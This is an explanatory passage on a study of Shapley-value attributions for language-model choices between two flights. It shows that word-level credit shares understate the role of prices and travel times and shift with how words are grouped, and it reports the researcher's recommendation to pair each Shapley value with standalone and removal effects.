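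Dividing credit among the edits gives a similar result. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together got more credit than the $150 price change in half of the 16 flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change got more credit in three-quarters of them. Every prompt in this comparison was a complete question that a researcher might have written, so mutilated text can't explain the result.

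The evidence that the scores themselves mislead comes from dividing credit among the words of a single prompt. Mohammadi split the flight question into 49 parts, each a word or a line break. The program added the parts in 1,000 random orders, with underscores in place of words not yet added, and averaged each part's effect. Counting the size of each effect but not its direction, the two prices and two travel times got only 11% of the credit for Muse Glimmer. The "B." at the end of the instruction "Answer with a single letter, A or B." got about 18%. The table compares the Shapley values with what each part contributes to the complete prompt. Positive numbers favour Flight A.

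| Part of the prompt | Shapley value | Effect in the complete prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "$200" (Flight A) | +0.19 | +1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.03 | +1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "B." (instruction) | −1.30 | −2.00 |

In the complete prompt, "2 hours" matters more than "B.", even though its Shapley value is less than a third as large. Flight B's high price makes Flight A more attractive, as one would expect, but the price's Shapley value has the opposite sign. This happens because the Shapley value averages over many prompts that are mostly underscores. A price means little in those prompts, but "B." still has a strong effect. When "B." is the only part present, it shifts the log-odds by −4.94, more than twice its effect in the complete prompt.

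The low share for prices and times also doesn't mean the models ignored them. In ten of the flight questions, one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, and all four models chose it every time, with a probability above 90%.

Both readings of the 2024 finding are therefore partly right. The models respond to details that shouldn't matter, but the word-level percentages don't measure how much the decision depends on those details in the prompt the model received.

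The percentages also depend on how the analyst groups the words. For Qwen, Mohammadi calculated the share attributed to the prices and times in all 16 flight questions under three groupings.

| How the analyst groups the prompt | Number of factors | Median share of the prices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Every word separately | 49 | 19% |
| Ten phrases, such as "costs $200" | 10 | 41% |
| Four values, with all other words as one factor | 5 | 65% |

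Part of the increase in the second row occurs because each phrase also gets the credit for the words around the price or time. When Mohammadi kept the words separate and tried other placeholders, with either probability or log-probability, the median stayed between 16% and 25%. The prices and times therefore get a minority of the credit across several baselines and scales, but not across all groupings. Counting words separately also favours the surrounding text, because if all 49 words got equal credit, the four prices and times would get only 8%.

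Text with a large effect can also get a small share of the credit. When Mohammadi added the sentence "You are a consumer" to Gemma 4 12B's instructions, the sentence got 1% of the credit, but the probability of choosing Flight A was 56% with it and 92% without it. Mohammadi suggests that the sentence changed how the model responded to the rest of the prompt, and that most of the credit for this went to other words. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting each Shapley value alongside the part's effect when it is the only part present and its effect when it is removed from the complete prompt.
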